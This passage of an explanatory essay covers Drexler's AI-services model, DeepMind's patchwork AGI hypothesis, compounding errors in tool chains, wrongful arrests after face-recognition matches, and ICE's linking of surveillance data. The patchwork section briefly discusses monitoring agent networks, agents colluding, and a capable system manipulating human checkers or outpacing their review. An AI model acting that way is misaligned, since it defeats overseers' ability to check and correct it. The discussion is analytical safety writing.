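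In the discussion below the retrospective, one commenter argued that GPT-4 was already closer to a single unified agent than readers of the report would have expected, because all its copies have the same memories and roughly the same values, and it isn't a set of modules. The retrospective's author conceded the point about modules but replied that GPT-4 answers requests, as a bounded service does, and doesn't plot with its other copies to achieve long-term goals. Another commenter objected that Drexler had never predicted that many different firms would develop the services, and remembered him saying that the whole ecosystem could fit on one floor of DeepMind's building.

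I find the point about shared ancestry more troubling for Drexler than the one about modules.

Most important AI products are now built on a handful of base models, and a fault in a base model can carry over to every product that uses it. If the planner and the critic are versions of the same model, the critic may miss the same problems the planner misses, which would make the check that Drexler relied on much weaker.

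### Drexler's second version

Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, admitted that he'd had "no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs". He kept the broader picture but treated generality as a specialized job within it. General-purpose models would act as coordinators that understand the request, keep track of the context and pass work to specialists.

His example is Biomni, a system from a research group at Stanford in which a language model draws on 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The model can plan an experiment, but it relies on the databases for information it doesn't contain.

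Drexler also made an economic case for specialists. The computing needed to train a model grows with its number of adjustable values, or parameters (N), multiplied by the amount of training data (D). Developers get the best results when they increase D in proportion to N, so the computing needed grows with N². The computing needed for one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train (500/50)² = 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together, the hundred models would have ten times as many parameters as the large one.

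The specialist models wouldn't hold ten times as much distinct knowledge, though, because each would have to learn grammar and basic facts again. Drexler also acknowledged that somebody has to know where a specialist would be useful, collect the data and judge the results, and the people who can do that mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments. Training one big model on everything had been easier, but he expected AI assistance to reduce these difficulties.

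The essay warns that a model specializing in coordination could direct enormous resources while having few capabilities of its own, so it could look harmless when tested alone.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler judged that events had supported his view, since systems of many components had become dominant and coordination was central to them. Under his approach, competing AI systems would propose plans, people would still choose among them, and other AI systems would carry them out in bounded steps. To stop the components from colluding, he would give them opposing roles and different training, and limit their communication.

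Drexler was assessing his own forecast here, and his record is mixed. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* cited a comparison of seven futurists' thirty-year predictions from 1995, in which Drexler came last. His predictions for 2026 included uploaded minds, revived cryonics patients and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. The same commenter credited him with a good 1986 prediction about global hypertext.

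### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind took up the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), which defines AGI as a system that can do any task that people can routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that this level of ability may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. Drexler imagined services that people develop on request, but Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a patchwork that forms by itself as agents from many companies start to trade and delegate work, because then no developer would be in a position to add safeguards.

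They illustrate the idea with a financial report:

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| A | Divides up the work and writes the final summary |
| B | Searches for market news and company filings |
| C | Extracts figures such as revenue from the filings |
| D | Runs code to analyze trends in the figures |

No agent in the example can produce the report alone. The paper predicts many such groups of agents because a top model costs too much for most jobs, and businesses often settle for a cheaper option that is good enough.

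The agents also need a way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues point to two standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, that let agents find one another's skills and tools and pass work along. Without a standard, connecting 10 agents to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate adapters, one for each pair. With a standard, each agent and each tool needs only one adapter, or 110 in all. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The network stays sparse while connections are hard to make, but if they become very easy, it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

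The change could also come suddenly. If somebody introduced a coordinator that was better at dividing up tasks and choosing tools, the network might be able to do things it couldn't do the day before, even though every other agent stayed the same.

That makes it difficult to know when a patchwork AGI has arrived. A company can test a single model before launch, but a network has no launch date. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and where clusters of agents keep exchanging large amounts of information. Tomašev and colleagues call these clusters "intelligence cores". If the change is gradual, monitors would have to watch the trend instead of waiting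 for a threshold.

One weakness of this test is that it depends on what counts as one member. A language model with a search engine and a place to run code could count as one agent or three components, and that choice determines whether the group has done something its members can't. The test also gets harder to pass as the members improve. If one agent learns to write the whole financial report, the network is just as capable as before, but the report is no longer something only the group can produce.

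Like Drexler, Tomašev and colleagues think a network could be easier to govern than one large system, because messages between agents are easier to observe than the processes inside a model. They propose keeping the agents in a controlled market with verified identities, tamper-proof records and automatic brakes. But they recognize that the market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and that every channel that lets it do so could also let harm out. They would have people check important outputs, but warn that a capable system might manipulate the checkers or produce more than they could review.

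### When people supply the missing skills

A patchwork could also include people, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably "trivializes the notion". If AGI means doing whatever people can routinely do, then any group with enough people in it already qualifies, including an accounting office with a calculator.

Their answer depends on how much the people do and who is in charge. If the AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs such as collecting a sample, the authors would call that a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

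The ranger and the town-hall clerk from the first section show why this distinction is useful. If somebody who only follows instructions took over from the ranger, the lynx project would stop, because nobody would be choosing the tools. The breadth of that chain came from the ranger. The clerk, however, could be replaced by anyone who can copy a name onto a cover sheet, and the files would keep moving. If a system can do a wide range of work while all its people have jobs like the clerk's, the general ability must come from something other than those people, and the claim is no longer trivial.

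I-XRAY falls far short of this standard because two students had the idea, chose the tools and decided whom to point the glasses at. In the weaker patchwork, software would choose the goal, and none of the many people carrying out the steps would control the overall direction.

The paper is inconsistent about how people and agents would divide the work. Its economic argument describes a mature network in which people mainly coordinate and verify, which is nearly the opposite of agents coordinating while people carry out errands.

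### How the predictions look in 2026

Drexler's description of how people would use AI has held up well. Companies sell AI largely as a service, and even the strongest general-purpose models use search engines, databases and specialized programs. Automation has also spread through AI research, as he expected. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

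Drexler was wrong to expect that the parts would be narrow. The examples of automated research in his 2019 report were narrow programs that searched for better network designs or settings. General-purpose models now do much of that work, and they lead on many tasks that he would have assigned to separate specialized systems. Ngo was closer, predicting that combining similar skills in one system would be more efficient. Drexler's revised forecast, in which large models coordinate great numbers of small ones, fits systems like Biomni, but the large models have also kept getting better at the specialized tasks themselves.

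Drexler's claim that self-improving agents with broad goals would offer "no compelling value" is harder to assess. Companies now eagerly sell agents, but most of these carry out assigned tasks, which Drexler would still count as services.

The patchwork hypothesis is newer, but part of the argument for it is already out of date. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. The best models of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and one model with search and code tools can write the financial report by itself. Large teams of agents are also common, but a team may consist of copies of the same model, which finish sooner by working in parallel but don't add skills that a single copy lacks.

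That leaves the original question without a clean test, because the broadest connected systems of 2026 have a general-purpose model at the center.

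## What happens to errors as they pass from one tool to the next?

A mistake by one tool can carry over into the tools that use its output. Suppose each stage of a chain is right 95% of the time, and a wrong answer at any stage spoils the final result. If the stages fail independently, the chance that all n stages are right is pⁿ, where p is the accuracy of each stage, or 0.95ⁿ in this example.

| Stages | Each right 95% of the time | Each right 99% of the time |
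|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

A chain of ten tools would fail about four times in ten even if each tool had passed inspection at 95% accuracy. For the chain to be right 95% of the time, each tool would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Some real chains do better than this because a later stage can expose an earlier mistake. If the classifier in the lynx chain labels an animal "leopard", the database of local sightings returns nothing, and the ranger checks the photograph again. If checks like this corrected half the mistakes at every stage, a chain of ten stages, each 95% accurate before correction, would be right 78% of the time.

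Other chains do worse because a tool's 95% score comes from the inputs its developers tested, but in a chain the tool receives whatever the previous stage produces. A classifier that does well on sharp daytime photographs may do badly on blurred ones from a night camera.

Shared training data can raise the chance that every stage is right, because the tools then fail on the same few cases, but it also weakens any check of one tool by another, as with Drexler's planner and critic. Two tools that are each wrong 5% of the time will both be wrong in one case in 400 if their errors are independent, but in one case in 20 if they fail on exactly the same cases. The second tool's error may then seem to confirm the first's.

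### Repairing one part of a caption writer

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, traced errors through a three-part system that captioned photographs. The technology is old, but the experiment is unusually clear. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, and a language model turned those words into hundreds of possible captions without access to the picture. A reranker then compared the captions with the picture and chose one.

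For 1,000 photographs, the researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output by hand, fed the corrected version back into the system, and had workers judge the final captions.

| Component that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The reranker mattered more than the detector, contrary to what the system's designers had expected. Because the reranker came last, correcting it could give a photograph a decent caption whenever the list contained one. But for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no good caption among the top ten, so reranking could not help.

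When workers corrected only the detector's list of activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, from 57.8% to 57.1%. A drop that small could be chance, but corrections did make some individual captions worse. In one photograph, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. The caption got worse after the list was corrected, because the language model gave such a low probability to a bear in glasses that it described a person instead.

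Nushi and colleagues also point out that developers sometimes tune a later component to suppress an earlier one's mistakes, and fixing the earlier one then causes new failures. A buyer who hears that one tool has become more accurate therefore doesn't know how the chain will behave until someone reruns all of it.

### One face against ten million

A police face search has few stages, but one of them makes an enormous number of comparisons. The software compares a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, with every face in a database. The false match rate, f, is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly calls a match. With N stored faces, none of them the person in the picture:

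- expected number of false matches = fN
- chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

For example, let f be one in a million. The vendor ROC (2025) quotes its results at this rate for tests in which face recognition software compares two faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the tests.

| Stored faces | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
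| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

An error rate that is excellent for unlocking a phone therefore produces about ten innocent people per search in a large database. (The second formula treats the comparisons as independent, which isn't quite true, since a database may contain brothers.)

Operators can reduce f by setting a threshold, a minimum similarity score that a face must reach before the software reports it. A higher threshold also causes more misses. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) separates "identification", which uses a threshold, from "investigation", which sets it to zero so that the software returns the closest faces it has, even if none is very close.

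If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list of possible matches is the wrong person. If police run 100 searches and only half of the culprits are in the database, even a perfect algorithm would produce 50 lists made up entirely of the wrong people. *Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025, describes a St. Louis database of more than 250,000 mug shots, all of people whom police in the area had arrested. Brooke Lima, a public defender there, said, "You've got a search engine that is determined to give you a result."

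### What the accuracy tests cover

The best algorithms do far better on NIST's tests than the illustration suggests. According to ID Tech, a trade publication, one company's software missed about one in 900 people who were in the database (a miss rate of 0.11%) and produced a false match in only one in 1,000 searches for people who weren't (a false positive identification rate of 0.001). With ten million stored faces, that false positive rate would require f to be about one in ten billion.

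Facial recognition results have kept improving. In 2023 Idemia, a French company, matched 99.88% of faces in a mug shot test with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest scenarios and had cut its errors by more than 40% since 2025 in a test that matches travelers with visa photographs.

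These scores depend on good pictures. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) mainly used 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST (2019) found that even among images it had collected for testing, at least 5% produced similarity scores too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a person would have to decide. Security cameras often catch people from above, in bad light, with their heads turned. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested how accurate the technology is when officers use such pictures and pick one candidate from a list.

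### From a photograph of a screen to a warrant

Robert Dillon catches crabs for a living in Fort Myers, Florida. In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police later arrested Dillon for it. The American Civil Liberties Union is suing on his behalf, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his side of what happened.

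An officer used a phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. In the photos, the man's face was at an angle and partly in shadow. The investigating officer sent images to nearby agencies, and a sergeant in Jacksonville ran them through a face search. The sergeant replied that the search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU alleges that the message left out how many other candidates the search had returned and how they had scored.

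A similarity score measures how close two faces are after software has turned each into a set of numbers. It is not the probability that they belong to the same person. Some systems give the score on a scale from zero to 1,000, which people are less likely to misread. The ranger in the lynx chain left out the classifier's percentage and so passed on a guess as a certainty. In Dillon's case the percentage stayed, but people who didn't know what it measured took it as near-certainty.

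The investigating officer telephoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. A colleague then showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, one of them Dillon's. More than two months had passed since the incident, and the manager had been busy with other work that night, but she remembered the man as a regular customer. She wrote that she was "100%" sure it was Dillon.

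The officer also asked for a search of license plate readers, the roadside cameras that record passing cars. The readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county in the three days around the incident. This was weak evidence by itself, since he could have come in somebody else's car, but it was independent of the face search and counted against its result.

According to the ACLU, the officer's warrant application left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the poor quality of the picture. The officer did include the 93% match and the manager's choice of the same man. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024, and Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

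### Why the witness agreed

The manager's choice of Dillon should not count as a second, independent piece of evidence, even though it matches the result of the face search.

The search had picked Dillon out of a huge database because he looked like the man in the picture. For the lineup, police chose five "fillers", people known to be innocent, who looked like Dillon. The fillers had no particular reason to look like the man in the restaurant, so a witness trying to remember that man would probably find Dillon the closest match. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told The Washington Post.

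Suppose a search gives police 100 suspects, of whom 50 are guilty, and witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 80% of the time, making 40 correct identifications. If the innocent suspects look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, witnesses who always choose one of six photographs will pick an innocent suspect about one time in six, or about 8 times out of 50. Of the 48 suspects identified, 40 are guilty, so the lineup has raised the share of guilty suspects from 50% to 83%.

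Now suppose that the innocent suspects are lookalikes and witnesses pick them 80% of the time too. Witnesses then pick 40 guilty suspects and 40 innocent ones. The share who are guilty is still half, so police have learned nothing from the lineup, but they now have a signed witness statement against each of the 80.

More accurate software or a larger database of faces could make this worse. When the culprit isn't in the database, either one will tend to produce a closer lookalike, who is harder for a witness to reject. As with the teddy bear in glasses, improving one stage can lead to a mistake at the next.

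By July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed an incorrect face search result. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the lookalike from a set of photographs. Having investigators compare the faces themselves doesn't solve the problem, because they see the same resemblance that produced the false match. In Michigan, software flagged Robert Williams's driver's license photograph as a possible match for a man stealing watches, and a trained examiner went through hundreds of candidates and chose him. She later testified about how well his lips and facial hair matched. Detroit police wrongly arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours.

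### Evidence that police didn't collect

The Washington Post obtained records from 23 police departments that were detailed enough to check whether officers had looked for evidence beyond a face search. Fifteen of those departments had arrested people after a face search without any independent evidence linking the people to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own rules. This is a count of departments, so it doesn't show what share of the arrests lacked independent evidence. Another 17 departments sent records that weren't detailed enough to judge.

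Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis was one of the people arrested. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform, and police searched the mug shot database with a blurry image of one attacker, who wore a hood and a surgical mask. The guard had a brain injury and told police he remembered very little. When police showed him six photographs, he first pointed to another man, and a detective then steered him toward Gatlin. The guard's choice was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Questioned by Gatlin's lawyer in court, the lead detective said he did not think this was a reliable way to identify a suspect. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

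Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks even though they already had DNA and fingerprints that pointed to a different suspect. He spent ten days in jail.

Jason Vernau's case is different because the face search was correct. After someone cashed a fraudulent $36,000 check at a Miami bank, the bank's investigator sent police the wrong video clip. It showed Vernau, who had cashed a legitimate $1,500 check at the same branch that day. The software identified him from the clip, and he spent three days in jail after an arrest that even perfect face recognition would not have prevented. According to his lawyer, police could have found the mistake by checking his bank account or the time of the transaction.

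More cases came to light in 2026. US Marshals had arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for a crime there. Lipps spent six months in jail and is suing for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating it, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026).

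The Jacksonville sheriff's office, which ran the search in Dillon's case, also had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina over a stolen car. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) describes another wrongful arrest suit, in Reno, Nevada, which concerns how police train officers to use face recognition and how much they rely on private security systems.

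### Fifteen cases, out of how many searches?

Police have a reasonable case for face recognition. They credit it with solving crimes in which they had a suspect's image but no name, and it helped them identify people who attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Investigators in those cases also collected phone location data and social media posts, and more than 1,200 convictions followed. Older methods also produce errors. Mistaken witnesses contributed to 986 of the wrongful convictions that have ended in exoneration since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, and most of those cases did not involve face recognition.

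Fifteen known wrongful arrests are also very few compared with the number of searches. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) reports more than 8,000 searches a month on Florida's shared system, or about 96,000 a year. Fifteen arrests would be one for every 6,400 of that system's yearly searches, but the 15 come from the whole country over several years.

That ratio makes the technology look better than it is, because many searches lead nowhere. A better comparison would be with arrests that began with a face search, but there is no national count of those. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* notes that police departments in 15 states gave The Washington Post records of more than 1,000 investigations that used face recognition over four years, but the records cover only departments that kept and shared them.

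The true number of wrongful arrests is also unknown, and 15 is a minimum. Police and prosecutors rarely reveal that they used a face search, and The Washington Post found only seven states with laws that explicitly require disclosure. Some innocent people may also plead guilty, which would make a false match look like a solved case. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024), said that people facing both a match and a lineup identification often come under heavy pressure to plead guilty.

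Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* defends the software by blaming the officers, and Vernau's arrest supports this argument. But some of the risk does come from the software. Seven of the eight people in the Post's wrongful arrest cases were Black, and federal tests in 2019 found that some algorithms misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as they misidentified white men. Blaming officers also doesn't explain why so many of them, in different cities, made the same mistake when their own rules told them to treat the tool as a source of leads.

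### Adding evidence from outside the chain

Williams sued Detroit, which settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its procedures. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), police now need independent and reliable evidence before holding a lineup based on a face search. A search result plus a lineup identification is never enough for an arrest warrant. Before seeking a warrant, a detective must document the other evidence and get approval from two supervisors.

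When police do hold a lineup, they must use a photograph of the suspect other than the one the search found. They have to show the photographs one at a time and record how confident the witness is, and they can't tell the witness that software picked anyone.

Investigators must also record how good the probe image was and how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but didn't come up. If the database has six photographs of a man and the search returned only one, the match may be due more to the lighting or angle of that picture than to his face. Prosecutors receive these forms whenever they charge someone in a case that used a search, so the defense can learn of any doubts about the match.

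Detroit also has to review its cases back to 2017 and tell prosecutors about any arrest that rested only on a match, or on a match and a lineup. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Most departments are under no such agreement, and a written warning does little if officers can ignore it. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy of treating face search results only as leads, but the Post found four cases in which they arrested people without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor defended them, saying officers should be free to use common sense.

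In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a Florence detective. Police had arrested Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank at the time. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling doesn't decide who wins, but for now it denies the detective the immunity that often protects officers from such suits.

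## What can governments do once recognition, records and location data are joined?

In most of the wrongful arrest cases, a detective had one search tool and did the rest by phone and email. A government can also connect its tools and records in advance, so that an officer who starts with a face, a license plate or a street gets the other details in seconds. This practice, called data fusion, links records from separate sources so that people can search them as one.

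### How separate files become one profile

Two files can be joined if they share an identifier, a detail that picks out the same person or thing in both. Suppose a government has three files. The first contains license plates, places and times recorded by roadside cameras. The second, from the motor vehicle office, lists plates with their owners' names and addresses. The third, from the immigration office, lists names, addresses and visa dates. An official who joins all three can find out which cars outside a certain clinic on Tuesday belonged to people with expired visas. No single file contains enough information to answer that question, and probably nobody collected the files with it in mind.

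Sweeney's match between hospital records and a voter list worked the same way. A fused system can run the match for everybody. It also lets an official start with a fact and get a list of people, as well as look up a person to learn facts about them.

Each new file tends to add more than the one before, because it can be paired with every file an agency already has. Ten files make 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, so an agency that already has a lot of data may gain the most from buying a little more.

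Joining files can also create mistakes, even when every original record is correct. Among 1,000 people who share a name and whose birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, about 23 pairs will also share a birth date, because there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 21,900 possible dates. A system that joins files on name and birth date would mix up the two people in each of those pairs.

Older systems needed a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number, to link records. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gives the example of FALCON-SA, a tool from the data company Palantir that linked government and commercial records for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Language models can sometimes link records without a shared identifier, as when they matched anonymous forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They can also read reports and transcripts that an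 analyst once had to sort into categories first.

### What ICE has connected

ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In 2025 and 2026 it used several tools that are fairly ordinary by themselves:

| Tool | Alone | What the link adds | What an agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | Captures a face or fingerprint | A possible name, nationality and deportation order | Whom to scan and whether to believe the match |
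| ELITE | Extracts addresses from records | A map of possible targets, with a file on each | Where to go |
| License plate readers | Record where a car has been | The owner's name, address and immigration history | Which car to stop |
| Bought phone location data | Shows where a phone has been | A likely home address, and so a name | Whom to look for, and where |
| ImmigrationOS | Little, since it sits on top of ICE's case files | One view of a case from targeting to departure | Whom to pursue first |

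ICE officers have had Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, since May 2025. An officer points a phone at someone, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection, whose software looks for similar faces. If it finds none, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, according to a privacy document described by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reported from the user manuals that the app can return a person's name, birth date and nationality, and show whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation.

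Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) counted more than 1.2 billion face images in the government databases behind the app. If a search covered all of them, even a false match rate of one in a billion would produce about one false match per search. EPIC (2025), a privacy group writing with the ACLU and others, described a "Super Query" function that gives access to records of vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms. DHS keeps the app's photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens and of people for whom it finds no match.

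Palantir's ELITE starts a search from a place. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported that the tool maps potential deportation targets, provides a dossier on each, and scores how likely the person's address is to be current. Officers can draw a boundary around a neighborhood and get a list of people inside it, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. This is the backwards search from the clinic example. The addresses come partly from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

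AI has a smaller role in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, which appears in DHS's public list of its AI systems. Language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, which are hard to read by machine. This is the translating job the ranger did in the lynx chain, and ICE officers would otherwise have to do it by hand.

In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract worth almost $30 million to develop ImmigrationOS, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. The system covers choosing targets, tracking people who leave on their own, and the logistics in between. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, couldn't establish from public records whether ELITE is part of ImmigrationOS, an addition to it or a separate product.

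Police plate checks are much older than these combined systems. NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) describes how officers can get a car owner's details from state motor vehicle records, and how ICE paid Thomson Reuters $5 million for plate reader data, which adds the car's movements. Minnesota and a few other states cut off ICE's access to their vehicle records through the main police data network. But ICE can buy similar information from data brokers, so these restrictions may achieve little.

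Phone location data usually comes from apps and may have no name attached. But a phone that is at one address every night probably belongs to someone who lives there, and address records can supply the name. A report by Mijente and two other campaign groups describes an ICE system called RAVEn that combines commercial location data with license plate records, surveillance footage and social media. According to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, the groups worry more about the links between tools than about any single tool.

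Those links are becoming permanent. ICE is building a shared data and AI layer across its enforcement systems, with 12 AI applications already in use, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reports that the agency also plans to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars more for records it can feed into a Palantir platform.

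### A van in Woodburn

Most of what outsiders know about how officers use these tools together comes from one arrest. On October 30, 2025, ICE officers went to an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon, a largely Latino town where many people do farm work. The officers later had to explain their actions under oath, and Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes what happened.

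The team used ELITE, which one officer, J.B., compared to Google Maps. ELITE marked people with an "immigration nexus," which could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, so someone who had arrived legally and become a citizen years ago could have one. The Portland field office sent the team to the complex. An officer called the complex "target rich" in a group chat because several cars there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus.

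Officers read out license plates at random to a colleague, who ran them through a database. They saw a man get into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. After they stopped the van, an officer used Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app, to scan the face of a passenger, a farmworker the court calls M-J-M-A-. The app returned a "similar person," but the officer wasn't sure it was her. A second scan returned somebody else, and both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

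The officers arrested her anyway. They wrote that she had entered the country unlawfully, although she had come on a valid visa, and sent her to a detention center in Washington state. ICE released her the next day without explanation and left her to find her own way home, according to the judge's findings as reported in The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Admit Using Creepy Spy Tech in Deportation Frenzy*. Officers detained at least 31 people in the operation.

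Officers made every decision in this chain, from choosing the complex to making the arrest. But they learned only about an area from the map and a car's owner from the plate, and nothing about M-J-M-A- from either. The only step that concerned her was the face scan, which failed.

J.B. testified about the first tool that "the app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong," and that officers still had to do their own checks. He also testified that his team of nine to 12 had a verbal goal of eight arrests a day. That goal gives officers a reason to keep going when a check is unclear.

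In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered ICE to stop making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer first has probable cause to believe that the person is likely to escape before a warrant arrives. He wrote that an arrest must be based on information "particular to the person to be arrested," according to Bloomberg's *Warrantless Immigration Arrests, Detention Blocked in Oregon* (2026). The government had argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director already required officers to assess the risk of escape. The government appealed in April, and the case was still active in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

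### A possible match or a definitive one?

DHS and ICE have described Mobile Fortify in ways that are hard to reconcile. The *Mobile Fortify* entry in DHS's AI list refers to "possible matches," but ICE told members of Congress that a match is a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. A 2023 DHS directive forbade officers to use a face match as the sole basis for enforcement. In November 2025, EPIC asked DHS whether that rule still applied.

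The first description fits the evidence better. CBP mostly used this kind of face-recognition software at border crossings, where officers can also check a traveler's passport. Wired's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* found that the app wasn't designed to identify people reliably on the street, and that DHS approved it after abandoning its own privacy rules. By one estimate, ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026. The known mistakes come from lawsuits and leaks, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

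DHS told NPR that the app uses a "deliberately high matching threshold" and doesn't draw on social media or other public sources. A high threshold reduces false matches, but immigration lawyers told NPR about clients whom officers took into custody even though the app had failed to identify them. If officers detain people whether or not the app finds a match, raising the threshold won't protect the people they stop.

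DHS classed Mobile Fortify as "high-impact," so federal policy requires testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. DHS's January 2026 AI inventory listed all of these as still in progress, eight months after officers started using the app. The department had generally filled in such gaps by July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. In the updated inventory, ICE moved a license plate tool from full use back to a pilot and removed the tool's safeguard entries.

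DHS applied none of the high-impact rules to ELITE, reasoning that it only tidies up addresses and that officers review and validate the results before they act. DHS therefore treated human review as a reason to require fewer safeguards. The argument might be fair for the address extractor alone, but it is much weaker for the map that officers used in Woodburn, where the later checks were a plate lookup and an inconclusive face scan.

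ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone, and new recruits could use it before passing their background checks, officials told Loftus (2026) in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*. Some local police now have an ICE face recognition app, according to Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. More than 1,000 state and local agencies could eventually get the app. House Democrats have proposed a bill that would confine Mobile Fortify to ports of entry and stop DHS from sharing it.

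### People who were watching

Joined records also let agents identify people whom nobody plans to deport. Emily, a Minneapolis resident, was following an ICE vehicle in January 2026 when someone in it photographed her and her car. Minutes later, a masked agent called her by name and recited her home address. She doesn't know which tool they used, but her license plate alone would have been enough to find both. She was afraid to drive home and waited in a restaurant for hours.

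Another observer in the city, Elle, said that officers called her by her wife's name. The car is registered to her wife. Officers made the same mistake in Woodburn, where they identified the car's owner from the plate and assumed the owner was driving.

In Maine, an agent told a woman who was filming that "we have a nice little database," and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. In February, ICE's acting director denied to Congress that the agency had a database of protesters. In October, *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* (Chen, 2026) relayed a report that ICE was compiling files on protesters from a Palantir system. The denial and the report could both be true in a narrow sense, because an agency that can search everybody's records can look up a protester without keeping a separate list.

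### Xinjiang's platform

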